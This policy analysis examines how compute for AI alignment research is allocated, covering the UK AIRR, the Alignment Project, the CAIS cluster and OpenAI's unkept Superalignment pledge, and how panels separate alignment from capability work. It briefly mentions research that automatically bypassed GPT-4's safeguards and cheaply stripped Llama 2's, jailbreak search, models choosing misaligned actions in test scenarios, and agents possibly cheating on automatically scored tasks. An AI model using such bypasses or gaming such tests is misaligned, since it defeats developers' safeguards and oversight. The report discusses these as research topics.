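The British government has been more open about wanting to influence what researchers do. In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), it criticised earlier allocation systems for putting the use of machines ahead of results, and promised "greater emphasis on shaping science". It also plans to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.)

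The government prefers "big bets over small wins" and does not intend to spread capacity thinly. XSEDE did spread its capacity thinly, which probably raised the number of papers but may have discouraged unusual work. Either policy could suit alignment research. A large experiment on training methods might need a big award, while a young field might gain more from many small ones.

The roadmap divides the AIRR's computing time into tracks. A general track is for shorter projects from universities, companies and public bodies. A "mission-driven" track supports subjects in the government's AI for Science strategy, such as fusion and medical research. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit each have dedicated access. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, uses its track to give promising start-ups access to the machines.

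The Institute's track is the clearest commitment to safety in either national pool. The Institute itself decides how to use the computing time, so its projects do not have to compete with fusion or drug discovery. The roadmap lists the track's uses as evaluating AI models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. Only some of this safety work is likely to be alignment research, since an evaluation may reveal that a model deceives people but not help anyone build an honest one.

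The roadmap's chapter on allocation gives no size for the track, and techUK, a trade association, responded that more detail was needed on the new allocation model. The missing figure will matter more as the AIRR grows. If the Institute began with 5 per cent of the 21 exaFLOPS, it would have about 1 exaFLOP. Its access would still count as dedicated whether it kept the same share or the same amount of compute. A 5 per cent share would be 21 exaFLOPS by 2030, as much as the entire AIRR in 2025, while 1 exaFLOP would be only a quarter of 1 per cent of the total.

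### The calls open to outside researchers

Alignment has not been a named priority in the AIRR's recent calls. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was open to researchers in universities and public research organisations for only a week, from 30 June to 7 July. Its four priority areas were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. An alignment project might have qualified as fundamental AI research, though the government particularly wanted work on embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical systems.

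The first call on the mission-driven track offered 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours for AI in science, according to the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity*. *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*, a notice from C2D3, a data-science centre at the University of Cambridge, lists the call's deadline as 21 December 2025.

By June 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, was offering a wider range of awards to universities, companies and public bodies. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes projects of 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the AIRR's main machine. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so it could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year. The largest award would use about 3 per cent of that, enough to keep about 160 GPUs busy all year, and the smallest would keep about six busy.

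UKRI lists six priorities: materials science, fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology, and AI for scientific discovery. Like the Energy Department's and EuroHPC's AI programmes, the call mainly favours using AI to study other things. Alignment could fit under the sixth priority, which includes new algorithms and software tools. But applications are assessed partly on how well they match the priorities, so a team that studies deception in language models has a reason to describe its work as a tool for science. The criterion on ethical and responsible research concerns how a team manages its own project, so it gives no obvious advantage to a project about making AI safe.

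The review method could add to the difficulty, because applicants assess one another's proposals, each reading up to five. If few alignment researchers apply, most reviewers of an alignment proposal will come from other fields. ESO's answer to this worry, that a large pool of applicants makes experts easier to find, works less well when the call attracts mainly materials scientists and biologists.

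UKRI then sorts proposals into three tiers and allocates some of the compute by lottery. Suppose a group of proposals has a budget of 10 million GPU-hours. The top tier requests 6 million and gets all of it. The middle tier requests 12 million, and a random draw allocates the remaining 4 million, so that tier gets about a third of what it requested. The lottery protects a solid but unfashionable proposal from losing because of a tiny difference in score, but it can't help a proposal that reviewers put in the bottom tier because it doesn't fit the priorities.

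UKRI and the government make the final decision, and they may pause any project to make room for urgent national needs. They could therefore prioritise alignment work if they came to see it as urgent. For now, outside alignment teams have no separate track. They may still win computing time, but the published criteria don't favour them over other AI research.

### A fund for alignment alone

The Alignment Project offers alignment researchers money as well as compute. The UK government announced the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It included up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services and grants of up to £1 million. In February 2026, the government put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard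 AI development*).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 of them, judging each on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, team and likely practical use. It then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The Institute funded 60 projects. That is at most 7.5 per cent of all applications, similar to the success rate for time on Webb, but about 59 per cent of those shortlisted.

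The number of applications shows that many people will propose alignment research when someone offers to pay for it, but not how many of them needed processors. One winning project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, uses the theory of rules and incentives to study how people could control AI systems. Work like this may need little computing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train AI models and plan to do so at a meaningful scale. A fund that offered only GPU-hours would be far more useful to the Stanford team than to the economists.

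The credits are also small compared with a national pool. At an illustrative price of £2 per GPU-hour, £5 million would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours. That is about 5 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and less than two of the largest awards in UKRI's call combined. If all 60 projects shared the hours equally, each would get about 42,000, though some teams will want much more than others.

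Because the field is small, the same experts can easily end up both advising a programme and benefiting from it. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, is one of the grantees. The Institute says its reviewers and moderation board made the assessments, so this overlap is not evidence that he influenced the award. The Rocky Worlds programme on Webb had similar overlaps and published rules on how its advisers could benefit. A dedicated alignment pool would probably need such rules too.

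In February, the government and the UK AI Security Institute both expected the fund to open a second round in the summer. By mid-August, the Institute's page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expected to run other academic grants. The same page describes the £27 million as already awarded, while the February announcement gave it as the total available. If the first round used nearly all of the money, that might explain the delay.

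Webb's applicants can try again every year, but the more than 700 teams that lost in the Alignment Project's only round so far have no date for another. This affects whom the fund can draw into alignment research. Researchers already in the field may look for other support, but a mathematician or economist considering a move into it has less reason to wait.

### A charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety runs the oldest dedicated pool in the table. Its cluster has 256 A100 graphics processors, and its staff help researchers use them. The Center has mainly served professors and their groups at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Staff approve each new project, and the Center's *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves AI's general capabilities.

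The Center for AI Safety (2024) reports that its cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, including 77 papers that year. The papers had more than 4,000 citations. One showed that researchers could automatically bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another described a simple lie detector for language models that works by asking them unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third found that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove most of the safeguards from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

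Some of the 109 papers use machine learning to detect malicious phone apps or find flaws in ordinary software. This work is useful for security, but it doesn't make AI systems more likely to do what their users intend, so it isn't alignment research in the strict sense. The count is therefore best read as covering both safety and security research.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much computing such work needs. If all 256 processors had run throughout 2024, they would have supplied about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 29,000 for each of the year's papers. The actual amount was probably lower, since no cluster runs constantly. UKRI's call had a minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours, on newer and faster processors, so many projects like those the Center supported would be too small for it unless their teams combined several into one application.

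By 2025 the cluster had become hard for newcomers to use. In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* stated that the Center was not accepting applications. By September the Center was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also supports the Alignment Project.

This rule is practical because people with grants can pay staff to use the processors. UKRI's call provides hours but no money, so some winners may struggle to use the hours. But under the rule, one funder's choices now determine who gets both the money and the hours. Physicists refused at CERN or Fermilab had another chance at a second laboratory, and pairing money with hours removes some of that protection.

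### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI made a pledge that sounded far larger than any of these arrangements. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. The company said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

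In May 2024, soon after both leaders announced they were leaving, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. Researchers could ask for extra processors between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

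Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company, but Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports them. Five sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

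According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older processors do less work per hour, so a company could meet a target measured in GPU-hours while giving alignment researchers much less computing power than the target suggests.

It is hard to say what would have counted as keeping OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its July 2023 compute. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. The reported figure of 1 to 2 per cent would clearly break the promise on the first two readings but could fit the third.

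The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, it would have grown eightfold by July 2026, and the company could have kept its promise with 2.5 per cent of the total instead of 20 per cent.

OpenAI could also argue that counting only the Superalignment team's processors may leave out relevant work elsewhere in the company, since the announcement said it expected many teams to contribute to alignment. And the four years don't end until July 2027. But outsiders can't check either point unless OpenAI publishes how many hours alignment researchers received, on which processors and for what work.

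Argonne already publishes the hours each of its programmes received on Polaris. An AI company has commercial reasons to keep its total computing power secret, but it could let an outside auditor compare the hours delivered with a target and publish only the ratio.

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is worth much less than a fifth of its compute would have been, but it is easier to check because the money goes to a fund outside the company and the Institute publishes a list of the funded projects.

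## Can an allocation panel tell alignment work from capability work?

Hubble's solar system panel can check whether a target is a planet by looking up its position. An AI proposal is harder to classify, because an allocation panel has to judge what the work is for and how others may later use it. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it a better product.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests one possible test. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case. For alignment research, a score of 99.9 per cent is therefore less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. A reviewer could ask whether a proposed experiment would search hard for these failures. But companies also look for failures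 in order to sell more reliable products, so the answer won't settle every case.

### Three sample proposals

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has a written rule excluding from its cluster work that improves general capabilities and work that improves safety only "as a consequence of improving general capabilities". Its examples of general capabilities are accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. CAIS particularly wants projects on transparency and on resisting adversarial attacks, but considers other subjects if applicants can justify their effect on safety.

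Suppose three teams apply. The first team's project is clearly eligible. The team wants to search for jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model ignore its safeguards, and then train the model to resist them. It will measure how often the attacks succeed and check that the model's scores on ordinary tests stay about the same.

Another team wants to train a model on a million more worked maths solutions. The team argues that a model that reasons better will make fewer dangerous mistakes in medicine and engineering. That may be true, but the whole gain in safety would come from better reasoning, so the rule clearly excludes the project.

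The last team wants to improve training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This looks like alignment research because it helps a system do what its users want. It may also make the model more capable in general, since people prefer answers that are correct and well informed. Some critics argue that alignment researchers' work on this method made ChatGPT arrive sooner.

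Reviewers applying CAIS's rule could reach different decisions on the feedback project. Read literally, the rule excludes any project that raises accuracy, even as a side effect. A more lenient reviewer might accept some improvement in accuracy if the project's main benefit was something else.

Asking the team what it plans to measure would help the panel. If success means that people prefer the new model's answers more often, any general improvement would count. If success means that the model stops agreeing with users who are wrong, while its knowledge and reasoning scores stay the same, the case for calling the project alignment work is much stronger. But the technique could be identical in both cases, and once the team publishes it, anyone could use it to make a more capable model.

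### Do safety scores measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether measures of safety are distinct from capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. Nine of the 12 authors were at CAIS, so the paper is not independent support for the cluster's rule.

They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most:

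capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

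They counted correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. In the table, higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
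| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisor | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. More capable models tend to score higher on MT-Bench anyway, so a promise from the feedback team to raise that score would do little to distinguish its project from capability work. A promise to reduce sycophancy would distinguish it better, because the more capable models in the sample were more sycophantic.

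The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the language models' accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1 per cent. For a model that is equally confident in every answer, the Brier score reduces to:

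Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Lower Brier scores are better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. One that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence scores 0.10. The second model scores better because it is more accurate, even though its confidence is less reliable. A panel would therefore need to know how a team planned to measure calibration before deciding whether the project was about safety.

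One commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, objected that newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. Another objection was that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that correlations depend on which models are chosen and don't show cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that will remain as models grow.

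A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. A test that gave out random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

These correlations are also hard for a panel to apply because they compare different models, while a project often changes just one. Suppose that, across models, each extra point of capability comes with 2 extra points on a safety benchmark. If a team's method raises one model's capability by 1 point and its safety score by 10, the capability gain explains only about 2 of those 10 points. The method may be a real safety advance even though the benchmark tracks capability closely.

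A pool could ask teams to report both changes for the same starting model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, because later robustness researchers abandoned similar controls that earlier work had used. A pool has more power to enforce them because it can withhold further compute hours.

### What newer studies add

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in its main analysis. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models differently. Those labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others under their own label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative.

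One widely reported measure of bias, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, followed reasoning scores more closely than other bias scores. In one example, a passage says only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so a better score doesn't prove that the model has become less biased.

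Refusal was easier to distinguish from capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a panel could ask a team working on jailbreaks to measure both. If the team measured only harmful requests, it could succeed by training a model to refuse almost everything.

Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test. Across 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score still had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test, so whether the benchmark appears to track general knowledge also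 depends on which of its measures is used.

The headline score was also flawed because calling every record unsafe would earn 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. A panel that relied on this score could reward a team whose model had learned nothing about safety.

How safety relates to capability also depends on the type of danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that the older model could not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Correlations between safety and capability scores can therefore help a panel question a proposal's chosen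 measure, but they can't determine whether the proposal is alignment or capability work. They also don't help with theoretical projects that use no benchmark, such as the one by two economists that the Alignment Project funded.

### Do researchers relabel their work?

Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, but do not measure how often it happens. Simon White describes astronomers rushing to call projects dark-energy research, but he does not measure how often this happens either. Webb's staff moved 13 per cent of Cycle 5 proposals to another subject category, which suggests that a proposal's subject can be hard to label correctly even when applicants have little to gain from a wrong label.

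There is more evidence from research grants, though most of it is indirect. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) examined more than 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and over 1.2 million links between those grants and papers. They trained software to give papers the same kinds of subject labels that the agency gives grants. In 70 per cent of the links, the paper had at least one label that its grant lacked. After they merged similar labels, the figure was 58 per cent, and in 11 per cent of the links the paper and grant had no label in common.

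These figures show how far results can drift from a grant's stated subject. Some researchers may have used a convenient label to win money, but others will have made an unexpected discovery, and the software also makes mistakes. Papers from calls on chosen subjects were slightly more likely to have unexpected labels, so choosing the subject didn't prevent the drift.

The researchers also had two experts classify a small sample of grants and papers by disease. The experts' agreement was 0.89 for broad groups of diseases and 0.68 for specific ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers of AI research might likewise find it easier to agree that a project concerns safety than that it concerns alignment.

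A Swedish study comes closer to testing how researchers respond to a funding call. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compares three groups for calls on chosen subjects: winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who had not applied. Another version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, reports that applicants' work moved closer to the subject of the call than non-applicants' work did, with no significant difference between winners and rejected applicants.

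If the calls caused the change, they seem to have done so without the money. Researchers may have developed a real interest in the subject while preparing their proposals, or used the funder's vocabulary in their papers. Some may have applied because they were already moving towards the subject.

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen compared researchers in Britain whose funder chose the subject of their grant with researchers who chose their own, 10,475 in all. The first group changed their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the grants ended.

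The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Switzerland and Norway shifted research more than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' other papers changed much less. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that it covered over 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others, including some from a Danish foundation.

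Relabelling would produce this pattern, because researchers would adapt the papers they were required to show the funder and leave the rest of their work unchanged. But an honest side project would produce the same pattern. A compute pool could test for relabelling more directly by having one group of reviewers read full proposals, including the introductions, and another read only the methods and planned measurements from the same proposals. If the first group classified many proposals as alignment work that the second group did not, the classification would depend heavily on wording.

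Relabelling also makes an imperfect panel's selections less reliable, even if its reviewers are as accurate as before. Suppose the panel classifies 80 per cent of each kind of proposal correctly, and 30 of 100 proposals are about alignment. It accepts 24 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, so 37 per cent of the accepted proposals are not alignment research. If free compute then attracts another 100 capability proposals written to look like alignment, the panel accepts 34 of the 170 proposals that are not alignment research, and they make up 59 per cent of all accepted proposals.

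### Checks on a project's purpose

A sponsor that issues a narrow call makes many of these judgements before anyone applies. The funder Open Philanthropy has published eligibility criteria for each of its AI safety research areas. One area covers the search for ordinary inputs that lead models to misbehave without being told to. Proposals in that area should focus on cases in which the AI competently pursues the wrong thing, which excludes simple failures of ability. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, by contrast, listed better model accuracy among its aims. With a narrow call, however, the sponsor has to know which questions matter, and may miss ideas it hadn't thought of.

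Specialist reviewers can consider those ideas, but they may disagree about the feedback project for the same reasons as everyone else. A capability researcher on the panel could help by judging whether companies would want the method for its performance alone. Ren and colleagues also warn that people often treat work as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it. Hiding applicants' names, as Webb and ALMA do, should reduce this effect, though it would also hide a team's record of keeping to its stated purpose.

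Milestones let the panel postpone part of its decision. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser explain that research grants are usually paid up front without enforceable goals, because nobody can specify the results of open-ended work in advance. Compute is easier to release in stages. CAIS approves projects for one or two four-month periods, with reviews in February, June and October, just after major conference deadlines. Project leaders must report on their research to keep access, and an extension depends partly on what the team has produced.

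CAIS limits how long these projects last but not how many GPU-hours they use. A larger pool could limit both. It might give the feedback team 40,000 of a planned 400,000 GPU-hours for a pilot, and release the rest once the team had reported the pilot's effect on both sycophancy and general ability. An honest test should be enough to release the remaining hours, even if the result is poor. Otherwise, teams would choose experiments that were almost certain to succeed.

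Audits are better at catching flagrant misuse. CAIS can temporarily or permanently suspend anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved project. But a log of processor use may look the same whether a team is training a model to be honest or to be popular, and audits usually find misuse only after the GPU-hours have been used. CAIS also stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run, so a single job on all 256 processors could use at most about 12,300 GPU-hours. This limit inconveniences legitimate projects as well as anyone trying to train a large model secretly.

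Applicants could also assess the possible harm themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that papers on alignment techniques include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. A pool could require one with each proposal and another with the results. Since applicants have a reason to play down the risks, reviewers would have to challenge these assessments.

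For the feedback project, a staged award looks more useful than a longer debate about whether to call it alignment or capability work. A small pilot could show whether the method reduces sycophancy without making the model generally more capable, though not what companies would later do with the method.

### How strict should the boundary be?

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that there is no clean technical division between safety and capability, and that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development. Interpretability research, for example, helps developers understand what they are building, which may help them build it faster. CAIS invites work on transparency, so a very literal reading of its rule could exclude research it wants.

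*Defining alignment research* instead looks for valuable properties, such as a focus on worst cases and a scientific effort to understand neural networks. On this view, a study of how networks learn might qualify even if companies could also use the results. A strict panel would probably reject the study, and might lose knowledge that later alignment methods needed.

Some people go further and want to advance particular capabilities because alignment researchers could use them. AI that was better at philosophy, for instance, might help with conceptual problems that are hard to test by experiment. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* also cautions that the problems holding back alignment often hold back capabilities too, so funding work to solve them could speed up both.

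The main argument for a strict boundary is that companies already have commercial reasons to make models more accurate and more pleasant to use, so a sponsor that pays for such work may be subsidising them. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. Their advice favours the jailbreak project over a general improvement in human feedback, although the correlations they report could change as models and training methods change.

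A strict rule also does less harm when a panel already has to turn away many clearly eligible projects. If a third of the Alignment Project's more than 800 applications had been disputed and a strict rule had removed them all, more than 530 would still have competed for its 60 grants. The sponsor might have lost some excellent ideas, but it would not have run short of projects. When processors would otherwise sit idle, a panel risks less by giving disputed projects a small first award, provided it can stop them before they use many more hours.

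## Would reserved compute add alignment research or pay for work already planned?

Additionality is the part of supported research that would not have happened without the support. Suppose an alignment team wins 20,000 GPU-hours from a public pool for an experiment. All 20,000 hours are additional if the team would otherwise have dropped the experiment, and none are if it would have rented the same processors. In the second case, the team can still spend the money it saves on something else.

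Reserving compute for alignment adds little research if the teams already have other processors, or if they lack staff, ideas or access to a company's models rather than compute. In a pool of fixed size, every hour that goes to alignment could also have supported somebody else's project.

### What do alignment experiments cost?

Some alignment projects use very little compute. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a total of about 153 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The training runs in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) needed two or three NVIDIA H100 GPUs at a time. The whole project used more compute than the published runs because some jobs failed and the researchers ran preliminary experiments, so estimates based on published runs can be too low.

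Training a model from scratch costs far more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on how its training text portrays AI. They added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The model then chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of test scenarios, down from 45 per cent. Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour.

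Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. If compute is proportional to the amount of training data, the last tenth takes roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. A team with a small award could therefore study much of the same question by starting from a model somebody else had partly trained.

A pool of 10 million GPU-hours could support 500 full runs like these, or 65,000 projects of 153 hours each. There are far too few alignment researchers to run 65,000 projects, so a large reserve can add much research only if many teams want to run expensive experiments.

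Evidence from AI research in general suggests that most projects use fairly little compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs. The median project in its survey of authors lasted 123 days, and four GPUs running constantly for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours. Studies that trained models from scratch used significantly more GPUs than others.

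Four is also about the number of GPUs that a typical academic AI researcher could use at once, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In that survey, 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs may be enough for most good questions, or researchers may be choosing questions that fit on four GPUs. Reserved compute would add far more research in the second case.

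Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the papers that reported their hardware in enough detail, ten times as much computing capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation ranking, and hardware explained almost none of the differences in ranking. But they measured the processors' peak speed rather than the hours used, and their sample could not include experiments that nobody could afford to run.

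### What do researchers say they lack?

Many researchers say they lack people. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research into AI reliability and security, names two bottlenecks: a shortage of people with the right technical skills, and uncertainty about which research would reduce risk most.

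Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They tried giving some of the work to AI agents, which had to find ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000 in computing and API calls (paid requests to a company's model).

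If agents can do this reliably, compute can partly replace staff, and a reserve could add more research than it could a few years ago. But this problem came with an automatic score, which most alignment problems lack. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing tests that agents can improve on without cheating. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the broader claim that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable.

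Alignment research doesn't seem to be short of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Experienced researchers who can choose good problems and supervise others are presumably harder to find. Free compute won't produce them, though it might make a university post more attractive to someone who would otherwise join a company.

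Outside researchers also lack access to the most advanced models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies often let external evaluators send questions and read the answers, but not examine the model's internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide whether to grant even this access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a fellowship that offers a stipend, compute support and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

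Extra GPU-hours can't remove this restriction. They are more useful for research on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave. Anyone with enough processors can examine or retrain these models.

Finally, teams differ in how easily they can get compute elsewhere. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a report by Politico, says that smaller laboratories struggle to rent advanced capacity because large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI companies. New donations give some teams another option. NVIDIA has promised British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 29 million GPU-hours a year. A British alignment team with a share of this would have less need for a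 public reserve.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a pool has 10 million GPU-hours a year, and alignment projects win 5 per cent of them, or 500,000 hours, without special treatment. The sponsor then reserves 20 per cent of the pool, or 2 million hours, for alignment. The first 500,000 hours of the reserve may change nothing, since alignment teams would have won that much anyway, so the reserve makes 1.5 million extra hours available to them.

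added research = extra hours × share used × additionality

High additionality here means that 80 per cent of the extra hours that teams use go to work that would not otherwise have happened, and low additionality means 20 per cent. In two of the four cases, the teams lack the staff to use 40 per cent of the extra hours.

| Illustrative case | Extra hours used | Added alignment research (GPU-hours) | Hours lost by other users | Hours lost per hour added |
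|---|---|---|---|---|
| High additionality, all hours used | 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.25 |
| Low additionality, all hours used | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 | 5 |
| High additionality, 40% idle | 900,000 | 720,000 | 1,500,000 | 2.1 |
| Low additionality, 40% idle | 900,000 | 180,000 | 1,500,000 | 8.3 |

The best case adds the equivalent of 60 full training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, and the worst adds nine. The sponsor would report the same 2 million reserved hours in both cases. If the pool released the 600,000 idle hours early enough for other users to use them, those users' loss would fall to 900,000 hours, and their loss per added hour would be the same as with no idle time.

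The low case may be less wasteful than it looks, because the reserve could work as an indirect grant. With all hours used, 1.2 million of them replace compute that the teams would have found elsewhere. If the teams would have rented it at $1.75 an hour, the reserve saves them $2.1 million, which they might spend on staff. This doesn't apply to hours won by relabelled projects, because those projects would not have paid for alignment work.

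Other users' hours fall from 9.5 million to 8 million, or by about 16 per cent. If their projects average 50,000 hours, 30 of the 190 lose their awards. If the cut is instead spread equally across projects, and the relationship between hours and papers on XSEDE holds here too, these users publish about 10 per cent fewer papers.

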